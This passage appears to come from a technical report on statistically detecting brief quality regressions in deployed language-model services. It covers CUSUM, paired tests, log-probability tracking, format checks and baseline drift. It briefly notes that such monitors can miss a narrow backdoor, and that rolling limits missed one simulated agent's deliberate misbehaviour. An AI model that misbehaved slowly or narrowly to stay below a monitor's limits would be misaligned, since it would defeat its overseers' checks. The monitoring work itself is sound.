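The researchers also trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, which made its answers more toxic. With a low tolerance, the test detected all five resulting versions every time. In a translation experiment, it distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a better translator, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples.

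These experiments compared fixed models, so any difference was present from the first prompt. They don't show how the test would handle a difference that starts late and ends after a few days. Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that affects only unusual prompts.

### Old evidence and restarted bets

A simpler bettor shows how accumulating wealth from the start affects the detection of a short drop. In the running example, this bettor expects the pass rate to fall from 58% to 38%. Each failed task multiplies the wealth by 0.62/0.42 = 1.48, and each pass multiplies it by 0.38/0.58 = 0.66. If the true rate is 58%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the odds are fair.

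A healthy day with 29 passes multiplies the wealth by about 0.017, and a faulty day with 19 passes multiplies it by about 57. By day 40, the bettor has about 10⁻⁷¹ units left. The three faulty days multiply this by about 180,000, far too little to reach 20. This loss is worse than the dilution in a whole-period average because the bettor loses nearly all the money before the fault begins.

Richter and colleagues' network can avoid most of these losses by betting very little while it finds no difference. But it trains on all earlier batches, so after a long healthy period it would probably learn too slowly from a short fault. A bettor who always bets on the average pass rate of all previous days provides a rough comparison. If each day's score equals its expected value, this bettor loses nothing before day 41 and bets nothing on day 41. Small bets on days 42 and 43 raise the bettor's wealth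 to only 1.8.

Starting a new bettor each day with one unit, betting on a pass rate of 38%, solves the problem of lost money. With the expected scores, the bettor who starts on day 41 has about 57 units at the end of that day and about 3,200 at the end of the next. However, the team can't keep the threshold at 20, because each bettor adds a separate chance of a false alarm. Over 80 days, a threshold of 80/0.05 = 1,600 keeps the total probability of a false alarm below 5%, and the bettor from day 41 passes it on day 42.

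With endless restarts, a false alarm will come eventually, so the team has to control the average run length instead. If nothing has changed, the combined wealth of all the bettors grows by one unit a day on average. It therefore takes at least B days on average for any one of them to reach B. The team needs to keep track of only the richest bettor, whose wealth is

Wₜ = max(1, Wₜ₋₁) × the day's multiplier

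Taking logarithms turns this into a sum that resets at zero, which is Page's CUSUM again.

The bettor still has to choose a pass rate in advance. A bet on 38% makes almost no money if the true rate during the fault is 48%, because the actual drop of 10 points is half the expected drop. A team could divide each day's unit among several bettors who expect drops of different sizes. If the team uses a neural network, it should also restart the training or give recent batches more weight, since restarting only the wealth would leave the bets too cautious.

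### A budget for false alarms

A monitor usually follows more than one series. Suppose a team tracks 4 models on 10 slices each, which makes 40 series, with 50 tasks a day in each. If each series has an average run length of 930 days, the team should expect about 16 false alarms a year. The expected number is the same even if the series aren't independent, though slices that share prompts or servers tend to have their false alarms at the same time.

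The team should therefore start with the number of false alarms it can accept. One false alarm per 90-day quarter across 40 series requires a run length of 40 × 90 = 3,600 days for each series. For a one-sided CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5, Noonan gives thresholds of 4.39 for a run length of 500, 5.07 for 1,000 and 6.67 for 5,000. By interpolation, the threshold for 3,600 days is about 6.3.

A stricter team might want no more than a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year. If the series are independent, each needs a run length of about 285,000 days and a threshold of about 10.7. The table shows how each budget affects the chance of detecting the three-day fault in one series by day 43.

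| Budget | Run length per series | Page's CUSUM, allowance 0.5 | Three-day moving sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One series, threshold 5 | 930 days | 92% | 98% |
| 40 series, one false alarm a quarter | 3,600 days | 75% | 94% |
| 40 series, 5% chance of any in a year | 285,000 days | 6% | 69% |

Page's CUSUM loses more power because it deducts the allowance every day and is tuned to a much smaller drop. Three faulty days are usually too few to reach its threshold of 10.7. The moving sum keeps most of its power here, but only because the team chose the right window. The last row also depends on the extreme tail of the noise distribution, where a normal approximation is least reliable.

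Run lengths are measured in scores, so scoring more often also uses more of the false-alarm budget. If the team scored every hour with the same threshold, a run length of 930 would mean one false alarm per series every 39 days.

Unlike an economic forecaster, an AI team can collect more data right after an alarm. It could keep the threshold at 5, accept 16 preliminary alarms a year and run 200 fresh tasks after each one. If it confirms an alarm only when the new pass rate is below 48%, a healthy model would fail this second check about 0.2% of the time, and a model at 38% would fail it more than 99% of the time. The team would then expect about one confirmed false alarm every 30 years, and the checks would require 3,200 extra tasks a year. The team has to run each check immediately, because once the service recovers, the new results will look healthy even if the alarm was right.

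## Choosing measurements that show a short drop

A detection rule can use only the information in the scores, so a team that wants to find smaller or shorter faults has to change what it measures. With 50 tasks a day, a 4-point drop lasting three days has an expected z-value of 0.99. A one-sided 5% test applied to exactly those three days detects the drop about 26% of the time. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on optimal tests, no other test with the same false-alarm rate can do better with the same pass counts. If a fault occurs entirely outside the hours when the tasks run, every test flags it only as often as it would raise a false alarm with no fault.

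### How many tasks a small drop needs

The scan over three-day windows raises an alarm when a z-value exceeds 3.22. For 80% power, the expected z-value has to be 0.84 higher than that. The number of tasks that must run during the fault is therefore

N = (3.22 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / θ²

where p is the usual pass rate and θ is the drop. For a drop of 4 points from 58%, N is about 2,510, or about 840 tasks a day for three days. A 20-point drop needs only about 100 tasks, or 34 a day. Both figures assume binomial noise and a known baseline.

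The tasks have to run while the fault is present, so shorter faults require more tasks per day. Suppose a 20-point fault lasts six hours. If the team scans every six-hour window that starts on the hour during the 80 days, the threshold rises to about 4.05, and the team needs about 150 tasks in the six hours of the fault, or nearly 600 a day.

Scores also have to arrive in time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes signals that need correct labels, which arrive late, from signals computed from the inputs alone, which are available at once. If a team scores answers by user corrections that take a week to come in, a three-day fault will be over before the team can score any of the answers it affected.

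### Running the same tasks every day

Running the same tasks every day lowers the noise below the binomial figure, because part of that figure comes from daily differences in task difficulty.

Suppose the model always passes 48% of the tasks, always fails 32%, and passes the remaining 20% half the time. Its average pass rate is 58%. If the tasks are new each day, the variance per task is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244. If the same tasks are used every day, only the uncertain 20% contribute, and the variance is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. With 50 tasks a day, the noise in the daily average falls from 7.0 points to 3.2, and the number of tasks needed to find the 4-point drop falls from 840 a day to about 170.

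*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the noise in an eval score into data noise, which comes from sampling the questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Their variances add up to the total variance. On a fixed set of questions, only prediction noise varies from one run to the next.

Real coding agents show the same reduction, though its size varies. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. One configuration averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, about half the 2.1 points that the binomial formula gives. Another averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, close to the binomial figure of 1.9. A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so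 these ratios are rough. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of the model's word choice) to zero did not remove the noise and sometimes increased it.

A team can estimate prediction noise more precisely from the results on each task than from the daily averages. In one of Wang's examples, with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate from the averages is about 500 times larger. But the task-level estimate assumes that tasks vary independently. If a slow server makes many tasks time out on the same day, the daily averages will vary more than the task-level estimate implies. A team should calculate both estimates and investigate if the one from the daily averages is clearly higher.

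A fixed set of tasks can also miss the same faults on every run. If a fault breaks 4% of task types completely, a random set of 50 tasks has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and running that set more often won't help. With 170 tasks, the chance is about 0.1%. For the same reason, running 170 tasks once is better than running 17 tasks ten times, even though the prediction noise is about the same.

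### Comparing answers task by task

A team without a reliable baseline can run a reference model on the same tasks, or use stored answers from a healthy day. Suppose both models attempt 500 tasks, and the reference passes 290 and the current model 270. The drop is 4 points. The four possible outcomes are:

| | Current model fails | Current model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model fails | 195 (a) | 15 (c) |
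| Reference model passes | 35 (b) | 255 (d) |

The 450 tasks on which the models agree contain no evidence about which is better. The evidence is in the other 50, which Kübler and colleagues call flips. If the models are equally good, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability one half. The exact one-sided McNemar test, which they adapt from a test of 1947, calculates the probability of at least b losses:

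p-value = the sum over k from b to b + c of C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 35 losses out of 50 flips, the p-value is 0.3%. A comparison that ignores the pairing uses only the overall rates, 58% and 54%, and its p-value is about 10%.

Pairing helps because the two models mostly pass and fail the same tasks. If they are equally good, the variance of the difference in pass rates is f/N, where f is the share of tasks that flip. With two independent sets of tasks, the variance is 2p(1 − p)/N, where p is the pass rate. With f = 10% and p = 58%, pairing reduces the variance from 0.487/N to 0.10/N, a factor of 4.9. Kübler and colleagues give a factor of about 5 for typical compressed models.

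For a true loss of δ and a threshold of t, the power of the paired test is approximately

1 − Φ(t − δ√(N/f))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The next table uses this formula and its unpaired equivalents to find the tasks needed for 80% power to detect the 4-point, three-day drop at the scan threshold of 3.22.

| Comparison | Variance per task | Tasks a day | Total runs a day |
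|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, different tasks | 0.487 | 1,670 | 3,350 |
| Known baseline, fresh tasks | 0.244 | 840 | 840 |
| Reference model, same tasks | 0.10 | 340 | 690 |
| Known baseline, same tasks | 0.05 | 170 | 170 |

Using a reference model takes four times as many runs, because its own prediction noise doubles the number of tasks needed and the team has to run both models on each task. The method in the last row needs the fewest new runs, but the team has to know the healthy pass rate on its exact set of tasks, which takes many earlier runs.

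Pairing saves fewer questions when the models differ more. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. Kotawala also warns of a common mistake. Several sample-size calculators return a figure based on the variance of one model, and a user who multiplies it by one minus the correlation gets half the correct number. In one example, this gave 515 questions when the comparison needed 1,028.

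### Small losses in real models

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to compressed versions of Llama and Mistral models, using up to 25,282 questions. They also ran four checks in which the model should not have changed, such as repeating the same command or using different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped in these checks, but the test found no significant loss in any of them.

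The smallest loss the test detected was 0.3 points, in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that stored its intermediate results at lower precision. This took about 20,000 questions, and the p-value was 2.5%. With that many questions, a one-sided 5% test detects a loss of this size only about two thirds of the time. The researchers also counted a model as worse if any of three related tests rejected at 5%, which allows a false alarm rate of up to 15%. The scan's threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.064%, so this result would not pass it. A team would need about 26,000 paired tasks a day to detect a 0.3-point loss with 80% power over three days whose dates are unknown.

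Another compressed version of the same 70B model had the largest loss, with accuracy falling from 57% to 18%. The researchers attribute this to a software bug because the model did much better when they spot-checked it in different serving software. A deployed service can have the same kind of fault, and a few dozen tasks are enough to detect a drop this large.

### Which tasks to keep

Tasks that never flip cost money and add no evidence, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing them. They ran a Llama model ten times, with a little randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning benchmark. The result never changed on 5,604 questions. Removing those questions cut the set by almost half but kept 89% of the flips caused by one compression method and 86% of those caused by another.

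This advice suits small losses from compression better than sudden faults. A task that the model always fails can't get worse, so a team looking only for declines can safely drop it. In the example above, 32% of the tasks are like this, and dropping them would cut the 340 paired tasks to about 230. But a task that the model always passes has no noise on healthy days, so even a few failures are strong evidence of a fault. Corrupted output or a broken tool might cause failures on exactly these tasks, and a team that had removed them would miss most of the drop.

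### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Scoring hundreds of programming tasks a day is expensive. A cheaper approach is to check whether the model's token probabilities have moved. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even if the model stays the same, because servers process requests in different batches and on different hardware. The method therefore compares averages from two sets of requests:

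S = the average over all tokens of |ā − ā′|

Here ā is a token's average log probability in the first set and ā′ is its average in the second. If a token is missing from a reply, the method substitutes the lowest log probability in that reply. A permutation test then pools the requests and splits them at random many times. The p-value is the share of these splits with an S at least as large as the observed S.

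To compare this method with others, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, by training them further, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that its statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

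| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944), so the clearest difference is cost, which is more than 2,000 times lower for the log-probability method. That method was also much better at detecting the smallest changes, including a single step of further training. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA training, which adjusts a model through a small number of added parameters, because its changes were hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

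The researchers then used the method on 189 live endpoints and found 37 suspected changes. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before it, and reported a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They set this very high threshold because nobody outside the companies knew when the models had changed. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not answer and two declined to give details. The 37 cases therefore show that large shifts occur, but not how many changes the rule missed or how many alarms were false.

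The rule is also poorly suited to brief changes. A three-hour fault moves a 24-hour average by only an eighth of its full effect. A three-day fault should produce one peak in S after it starts and another after it ends. But when the second peak arrives, the first is still among the 100 hourly values used to calculate the recent average and standard deviation. If the peaks are equally high, the second is at most about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so the rule would report the start of the fault and miss the recovery.

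Many teams can't use the method because it requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

### Detecting changes from output alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. When two tokens are almost tied, tiny numerical differences between requests determine which one the model returns, so both appear across repeated requests. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to small changes grows without limit for tied prompts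 and vanishes for all others.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Send many short random prompts three times each at a temperature of zero, and keep five that produce more than one reply.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times to record its usual mix of replies.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times.
4. For each prompt, add up the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies and halve the total. Average the five results.

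For a prompt with an even split between two tokens, this distance is 0.5 once the model always returns the same one. A healthy model also returns the same token three times in a row for a quarter of such prompts. The average reaches 0.5 only if this happens for all five prompts, which has a probability of about 0.1%. With hourly checks, that would still cause a false alarm about every 43 days.

On an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best earlier output-only method needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The researchers counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least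 four days and then above it for at least four. That rule excludes three-day regressions, so a team looking for them would need a shorter minimum duration and more prompts or samples to control false alarms.

Other output-only methods use more requests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses 800 short requests per check, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 for less than five cents.

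### A changed model may not be a worse one

All these signals can show that the model's behaviour changed, but not whether it got worse. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change at the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Miao and colleagues found that a different system prompt or setting can make their test reject the null hypothesis even when the model is the same.

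The share of answers that flip between right and wrong is a poor guide to whether a model's accuracy has dropped. Kübler and colleagues found that two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B flipped on almost the same share of questions, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first was as accurate as the original because its gains and losses cancelled out, while the second had lost 0.8 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.002%.

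A single-token check can also miss a fault that affects users. For example, a fault that cuts off long answers may leave the first token unchanged.

A change signal is most useful for deciding when to score the model. A customer without a release log can use the date of a token-probability alarm as the suspect date that the S test needs. If the team decides in advance to test the three days after each such alarm, the threshold falls from 3.22 to 1.645. Finding the 4-point drop then takes about 130 paired tasks a day instead of 340, and the team has to run them only after an alarm. In the live trial of log-probability tracking, there were 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, even if every change were harmless, a 5% test after each one would raise a false alarm about once in 23 years per endpoint.

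The team should still score some tasks every day, because a fault outside the model, such as a broken search tool, can make the service worse without affecting the reply to "x".

### Slices and format checks

An update can improve most tasks while breaking one kind. Suppose a service receives 10% of its requests for structured output, such as JSON, and an update has the following effect for three days:

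| Slice | Share of requests | Usual pass rate | Pass rate after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | 10% | 85% | 55% |
| Everything else | 90% | 55% | 60% |
| Overall | 100% | 58% | 59.5% |

The overall pass rate rises by 1.5 points, so a one-sided test on it is unlikely to detect the 30-point drop, however many tasks the team runs.

Testing each slice separately finds a three-day fault in one slice only if that slice has enough tasks. If the team samples 50 tasks a day in proportion to traffic, a slice with a tenth of the traffic gets five a day, or 15 during the fault. With ten slices and 78 three-day windows in each, the Bonferroni correction limits the false alarm probability to 0.05/780 per window. To raise an alarm, the model has to fail at least 10 of the slice's 15 tasks, which happens only about 8% of the time during the fault. With 50 tasks a day from this slice,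 the test would almost always find the fault. A team should therefore sample important slices more heavily than their share of traffic, and weight each slice by its traffic share when calculating the overall rate.

Kübler and colleagues offer a paired test for this problem. For each slice, the test calculates how far losses exceed the expected half of the flips, divides that excess by its standard error, and then takes the largest result across slices. The threshold comes from simulating flips with even odds. In their synthetic experiments, this test was the most powerful when only one slice got worse, but pooling all the flips was better when every slice did. For one compressed Llama model, the p-value was 21% with the pooled test and 1.4% with the largest-drop test. A single p-value of 1.4% among 17 model variants is only weak evidence that the model got worse.

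Chishti and colleagues recommend organizing tests by the harm a failure would cause. A team writes a production contract, a list of measurable requirements, and blocks or reviews any update that violates one. In their example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, all JSON must follow the required format, and no code may fail a security check. Their trial found several failures that such checks would catch, including one Claude model that wrapped its output in extra data and another that wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. But the researchers generated the responses by hand through a website, mostly compared different models rather than one model over time, and chose their thresholds by intuition. The trial shows that such checks are feasible, but it doesn't measure how often they would catch a fault or raise a false alarm.

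Raising an alarm whenever the pass rate falls below 100% is a poor rule unless failures are impossible on healthy days. If a healthy model produces valid JSON 99.5% of the time, at least one of 50 daily checks will fail on 22% of days. Requiring at least three failures for an alarm reduces the false alarm rate to about 0.2% a day. If a fault then lowers the rate of valid JSON to 90%, this rule detects it on the first day about 89% of the time. For a drop of the same size in the 58% pass rate, a rule with a similar false alarm rate would detect it on a given day less than 10% of the time.

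Format checks are also easy to run on every live response, since a program can do them without knowing the correct answer. They can't replace scored tasks, however, because a model can return valid JSON with the wrong contents.

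## Keeping a valid baseline when the system keeps changing

A deployed system's pass rate changes even when nothing is wrong, so a team that never updates its baseline gets false alarms or misses faults. But if the team updates it too quickly, a fault soon becomes part of the baseline.

### What moves the baseline

| Cause | Effect on healthy scores | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Intended update | The level jumps and stays there | A constant mean (Diebold–Mariano test, scan, Page's CUSUM) |
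| Different user requests | Level and noise both change | Healthy days with the same distribution (S test, MAX) |
| New grader or test harness | Scores shift, change order or bunch together | A score that always measures the same thing (all tests) |
| Server load | Scores follow daily and weekly cycles | Independent scores (binomial noise, scan thresholds) |
| Agents that learn | The level wanders | A stable long-run variance (all tests that estimate one) |

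An update shifts a model's baseline performance once, but an outside customer may not know when. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models' predictions about materials for 18 months and traced one large shift in accuracy that happened within a day to a change in the provider's endpoint.

Harder requests lower the pass rate of an unchanged model and can also change the noise. If the pass rate of a format check falls from 95% to 85%, the noise in its daily pass rate, at 50 tasks a day, rises from 3.1 to 5.0 percentage points. New kinds of request can also make a grader less reliable. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for an unchanged language model grader agreeing less with human graders as the cases change.

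Replacing the grader can shift the average score and also erase differences between outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific justification for each. Subtracting a constant corrects a uniform shift, but no correction can recover differences that the grader no longer records. Code tests are less exposed to this problem, although a shorter time limit in the test harness would also lower the pass rate.

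The evidence that server load affects model performance is mixed. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for nearly three months. They found no trend, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and together moved the score by up to 14 points out of 100. The 20% probably includes some noise, because the researchers counted only the cycles that stood out in the same data. They suggest that server load caused the cycles but did not test this. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1 answered faster at the weekend while its average performance stayed fairly stable, but that check covered only five days.

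### A fixed baseline

The simplest remedy is to estimate the average score and the noise from a healthy period and keep both fixed. This baseline needs no maintenance, and later faults can't distort it.

Any error in a fixed baseline is permanent. In the running example, the average of 40 healthy days has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the baseline is one point too high, Page's CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 raises a false alarm about every 300 days instead of every 930. If harder requests then lower the healthy rate by 4 points, false alarms come about every 29 days.

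An improvement can make a later fault harder to detect if the baseline isn't updated. Suppose an update raises the healthy rate from 58% to 62%, and a fault then lowers it by 20 points to 42%. Measured from the old baseline, the drop is only 16 points, and the chance of an alarm by the third day falls from 92% to about 60%.

### A rolling baseline

A rolling baseline uses only recent days, so it follows lasting changes automatically. Disease-surveillance systems have long used this method to look for outbreaks in daily counts. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) gives the formulas for two common versions, C1 and C2. C1 uses the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days. C2 also uses seven days but skips the two just before the current day. Both raise an alarm when the current count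 is more than three standard deviations above the mean.

The table shows the results of applying both versions to the pass rates in the running example to detect drops instead of rises. The noise estimate is the square root of the expected sample variance. A negative value in the last two columns means the score is above its baseline.

| Day | Pass rate | Baseline without gap | Noise estimate without gap | Drop ÷ noise without gap | Drop ÷ noise with two-day gap |
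|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 38% | 58.0% | 7.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 42 | 38% | 55.1% | 10.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 43 | 38% | 52.3% | 12.0 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 44 | 58% | 49.4% | 12.8 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

Without the two-day gap between the reference window and the day being tested, the reference for the second day of a fault would include the first. Faulty days lower the reference mean and inflate the noise estimate, as they can in the S test, so the third faulty day would look almost normal. The gap keeps a three-day fault out of its own reference, but if a fault lasts longer, the reference for its fourth day includes the first.

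From day 44 to day 48, after the fault has ended, the version without a gap still has all three faulty days in its baseline window. If the fault returned during that time, a score of 38% would be below the baseline by only 0.9 times the estimated noise. A healthy score is 8.6 points above the baseline. If the team held the noise estimate at 7 points and also ran a CUSUM for improvements, the recovery alone would bring the CUSUM's total to about 4, close to the threshold of 5. After a fault that filled the whole seven-day window, the baseline would be 38%, and the recovery would look like a 20-point improvement.

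A short window also gives an unreliable noise estimate. With seven healthy days, the three-standard-deviation rule has a false alarm rate of about 1.5% a day, compared with 0.13% if the noise is known. To get one false alarm in 930 days, the team would have to raise the limit to about 5.5 standard deviations. The test would then detect a single faulty day only about 10% of the time, compared with about 31% for a 28-day window and 42% with known noise at the same false alarm rate.

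Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, found a similar advantage in real hospital and clinic data. They added extra cases to single days and adjusted every method to flag 1% of days. Lengthening the baseline from 7 days to 28 raised detection from 52% to 62% in military clinics and from 50% to 63% in emergency departments. The longer baseline didn't predict the next count any better, but it gave a more stable estimate of the noise.

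Tokars and colleagues also tried separate baselines for weekdays and weekends. With the 28-day baseline, this raised detection from 62% to 77% in the clinics, which had far fewer patients at weekends. In the emergency departments, which had almost no weekly pattern, detection fell slightly because the separate baselines had to use data from older days. An AI team should therefore check for a weekly cycle before splitting its baseline.

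Some surveillance systems also limit the influence of past outbreaks on the baseline. The Farrington method, which Noufaily and colleagues tested, gives less weight to days far above their expected count. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a system that corrects flagged values before they enter the baseline and leaves a ten-day gap between the baseline and the day being tested. Such filters protect the baseline from past faults but make it slower to adjust to a lasting change, because the first days at the new level look like faults.

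### A steady improvement hides part of the drop

Any average of past scores lags behind a trend. Suppose the healthy pass rate rises by 0.25 points a day, roughly the pace at which frontier models improved on SWE-Bench Pro. The baseline is then too low by 0.25 points for each day of its scores' average age. The table shows how large a 20-point drop on day 42 appears with a clean reference.

| Baseline | Average age | Hidden part | Apparent drop |
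|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days, after a two-day gap | 6 days | 1.5 points | 18.5 points |
| 28 days, after a two-day gap | 16.5 days | 4.1 points | 15.9 points |
| Fixed, days 1 to 40 | 21.5 days | 5.4 points | 14.6 points |

When scores are trending upward, a longer baseline window measures the noise better but hides more of the drop. A downward trend makes real drops look larger and healthy days look bad. In simulations with ten different trends, *Hybrid Smoothing for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2024) likewise found that jumps were easier to detect when they went in the same direction as the trend.

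The team could fit a straight line to the window and extend it to the current day. This removes the lag but adds noise. With a 28-day window and a two-day gap, the standard error of the baseline rises from 1.3 points to 3.0. With a seven-day window it would be 8.3 points, more than the noise of a single daily score.

### Fixed and rolling limits for agents that learn

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared fixed and rolling baselines in a simulation where healthy behaviour kept changing. Five agents, each built on GPT-4o-mini with its own memory, asked one another questions from a set of 50. Forty had fixed answers, while the other ten had a 4% chance of a new correct answer at each step, so the agents had to keep learning from one another. Agents that didn't replace old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten.

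The researchers summarized the agents' responses at each step as a single number and raised an alarm when that number left its control limits. They tried fixed limits, calculated from steps 100 to 300, and rolling limits, calculated from the previous 200 steps. As the agents learned, the number drifted below the fixed limits and caused repeated alarms, although nothing was wrong. It stayed mostly within the rolling limits.

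Rolling limits have the opposite weakness. Helm and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, a lasting shift of any size raises the chance of an alarm above the false alarm rate only until the window has filled with observations made after the shift. A CUSUM with a rolling reference also stops accumulating evidence at that point. A change that is slow compared with the window may never cause an alarm, and in the simulations the missed changes included deliberate misbehaviour by one agent. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between tolerating learning and detecting slow harmful change.

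The trade-off matters less for a brief regression, which ends long before it could fill a 200-step window. It also depends on which score the team tracks. The agents' accuracy on the 40 unchanging questions was nearly perfect, so fixed limits on that accuracy would probably have caused few of these false alarms. The team can also prevent learning from affecting the comparison by restoring the same memory before every test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes holding an agent's model version, tools and initial memory fixed while measuring its normal variation. Such a test would miss faults caused by what the live agent has stored since that memory was saved.

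### Restarting after an announced update

A team that knows its release dates can keep the baseline fixed between releases and build a new one after each, so that the old version's scores can't distort the new baseline. Xie likewise notes that after a break, old guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt.

Restarting the baseline after each release leaves a period with no reliable baseline, just when a fault is most likely. If the fault in the running example begins with a release and the team uses the next 20 days as its new baseline, the team misses the fault and gets a baseline of 55% instead of 58%. A team that releases every week would never finish the 20 days. Unannounced changes don't trigger a restart.

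The team can shorten this period by running the old and new versions on the same tasks at release, then moving the old baseline by the difference. If 10% of the results differ between versions, 500 paired tasks measure the difference with a standard error of 1.4 points. At 50 fresh tasks a day, reaching the same precision would take 25 days. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of tasks and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. The permanent set makes versions comparable, and the fresh one can reveal a fault that affects only new kinds of request.

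### A pinned reference model

Pairing the current model with an unchanged reference model, on the same tasks and with the same grader, can also cancel some of the baseline's movement. Let X be the current model's score on day t and R the reference model's:

Xₜ = μ + sₜ + a·cₜ + eₜ

Rₜ = ρ + vₜ + b·cₜ + rₜ

Here μ and ρ are the usual levels, sₜ and vₜ are changes in each model alone, and cₜ is an influence on both, such as harder tasks. The constants a and b give each model's sensitivity to that influence, and eₜ and rₜ are noise. The difference is

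Xₜ − Rₜ = (μ − ρ) + (sₜ − vₜ) + (a − b)·cₜ + (eₜ − rₜ)

The shared influence cancels completely only if a = b. Suppose the current model passes 58% of tasks and the reference passes 48%, and then a tenth of the tasks are replaced by ones that neither model can solve. The pass rates fall to 52.2% and 43.2%, so the current model's score drops by 5.8 points, but the difference between the models shrinks by only one point.

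Pairing also lowers the noise. If 10% of the results flip on a healthy day, the 20-point drop is 4.5 times the daily noise instead of 2.9, but pairing requires 50 extra runs a day. As the models become more different, this advantage shrinks and a and b are less likely to match.

Subtracting the reference model's score can also hide a real fault. If both models use the same broken search tool and both lose 20 points, the difference stays the same. If only the reference model has a fault, the difference rises as if the current model had improved, which can hide a drop in the current model at the same time. The team should monitor both scores as well as the difference.

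Keeping the reference unchanged is hard because even an endpoint with a fixed version name can change, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) compared 14 deployments on two days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs within each day, but its label for one or two prompts changed between the days. A team has more control over an open-weight model on its own server, but the paper found that stable output still depended on how the server processed requests, and a setting that made results independent of batching lengthened the run by 18%. A private reference also doesn't share the provider's server load, so the effects of that load no longer cancel out when the monitored model is compared with the reference.

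Teams can use a fixed set of answers, instead of a pinned model, to distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the deployed system. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the current grader repeatedly re-score 200 stored answers that people had already rated. The deployed system can't affect these answers, so a new gap between the grader's scores and the human ratings suggests that the grader has changed.

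Li simulated streams of 1,200 items, re-scoring one stored answer after every five items. The method detected a real change of grader version in all 60 streams of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With only 50 stored answers and one check per 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. The full monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong grader score every item. It typically took about 500 items to detect the version change, or ten days at 50 answers a day, so this method is too slow to explain a subtle three-day change. Li also tested the common practice of repeating a rolling 5% test after every observation, which raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams of assistant answers.

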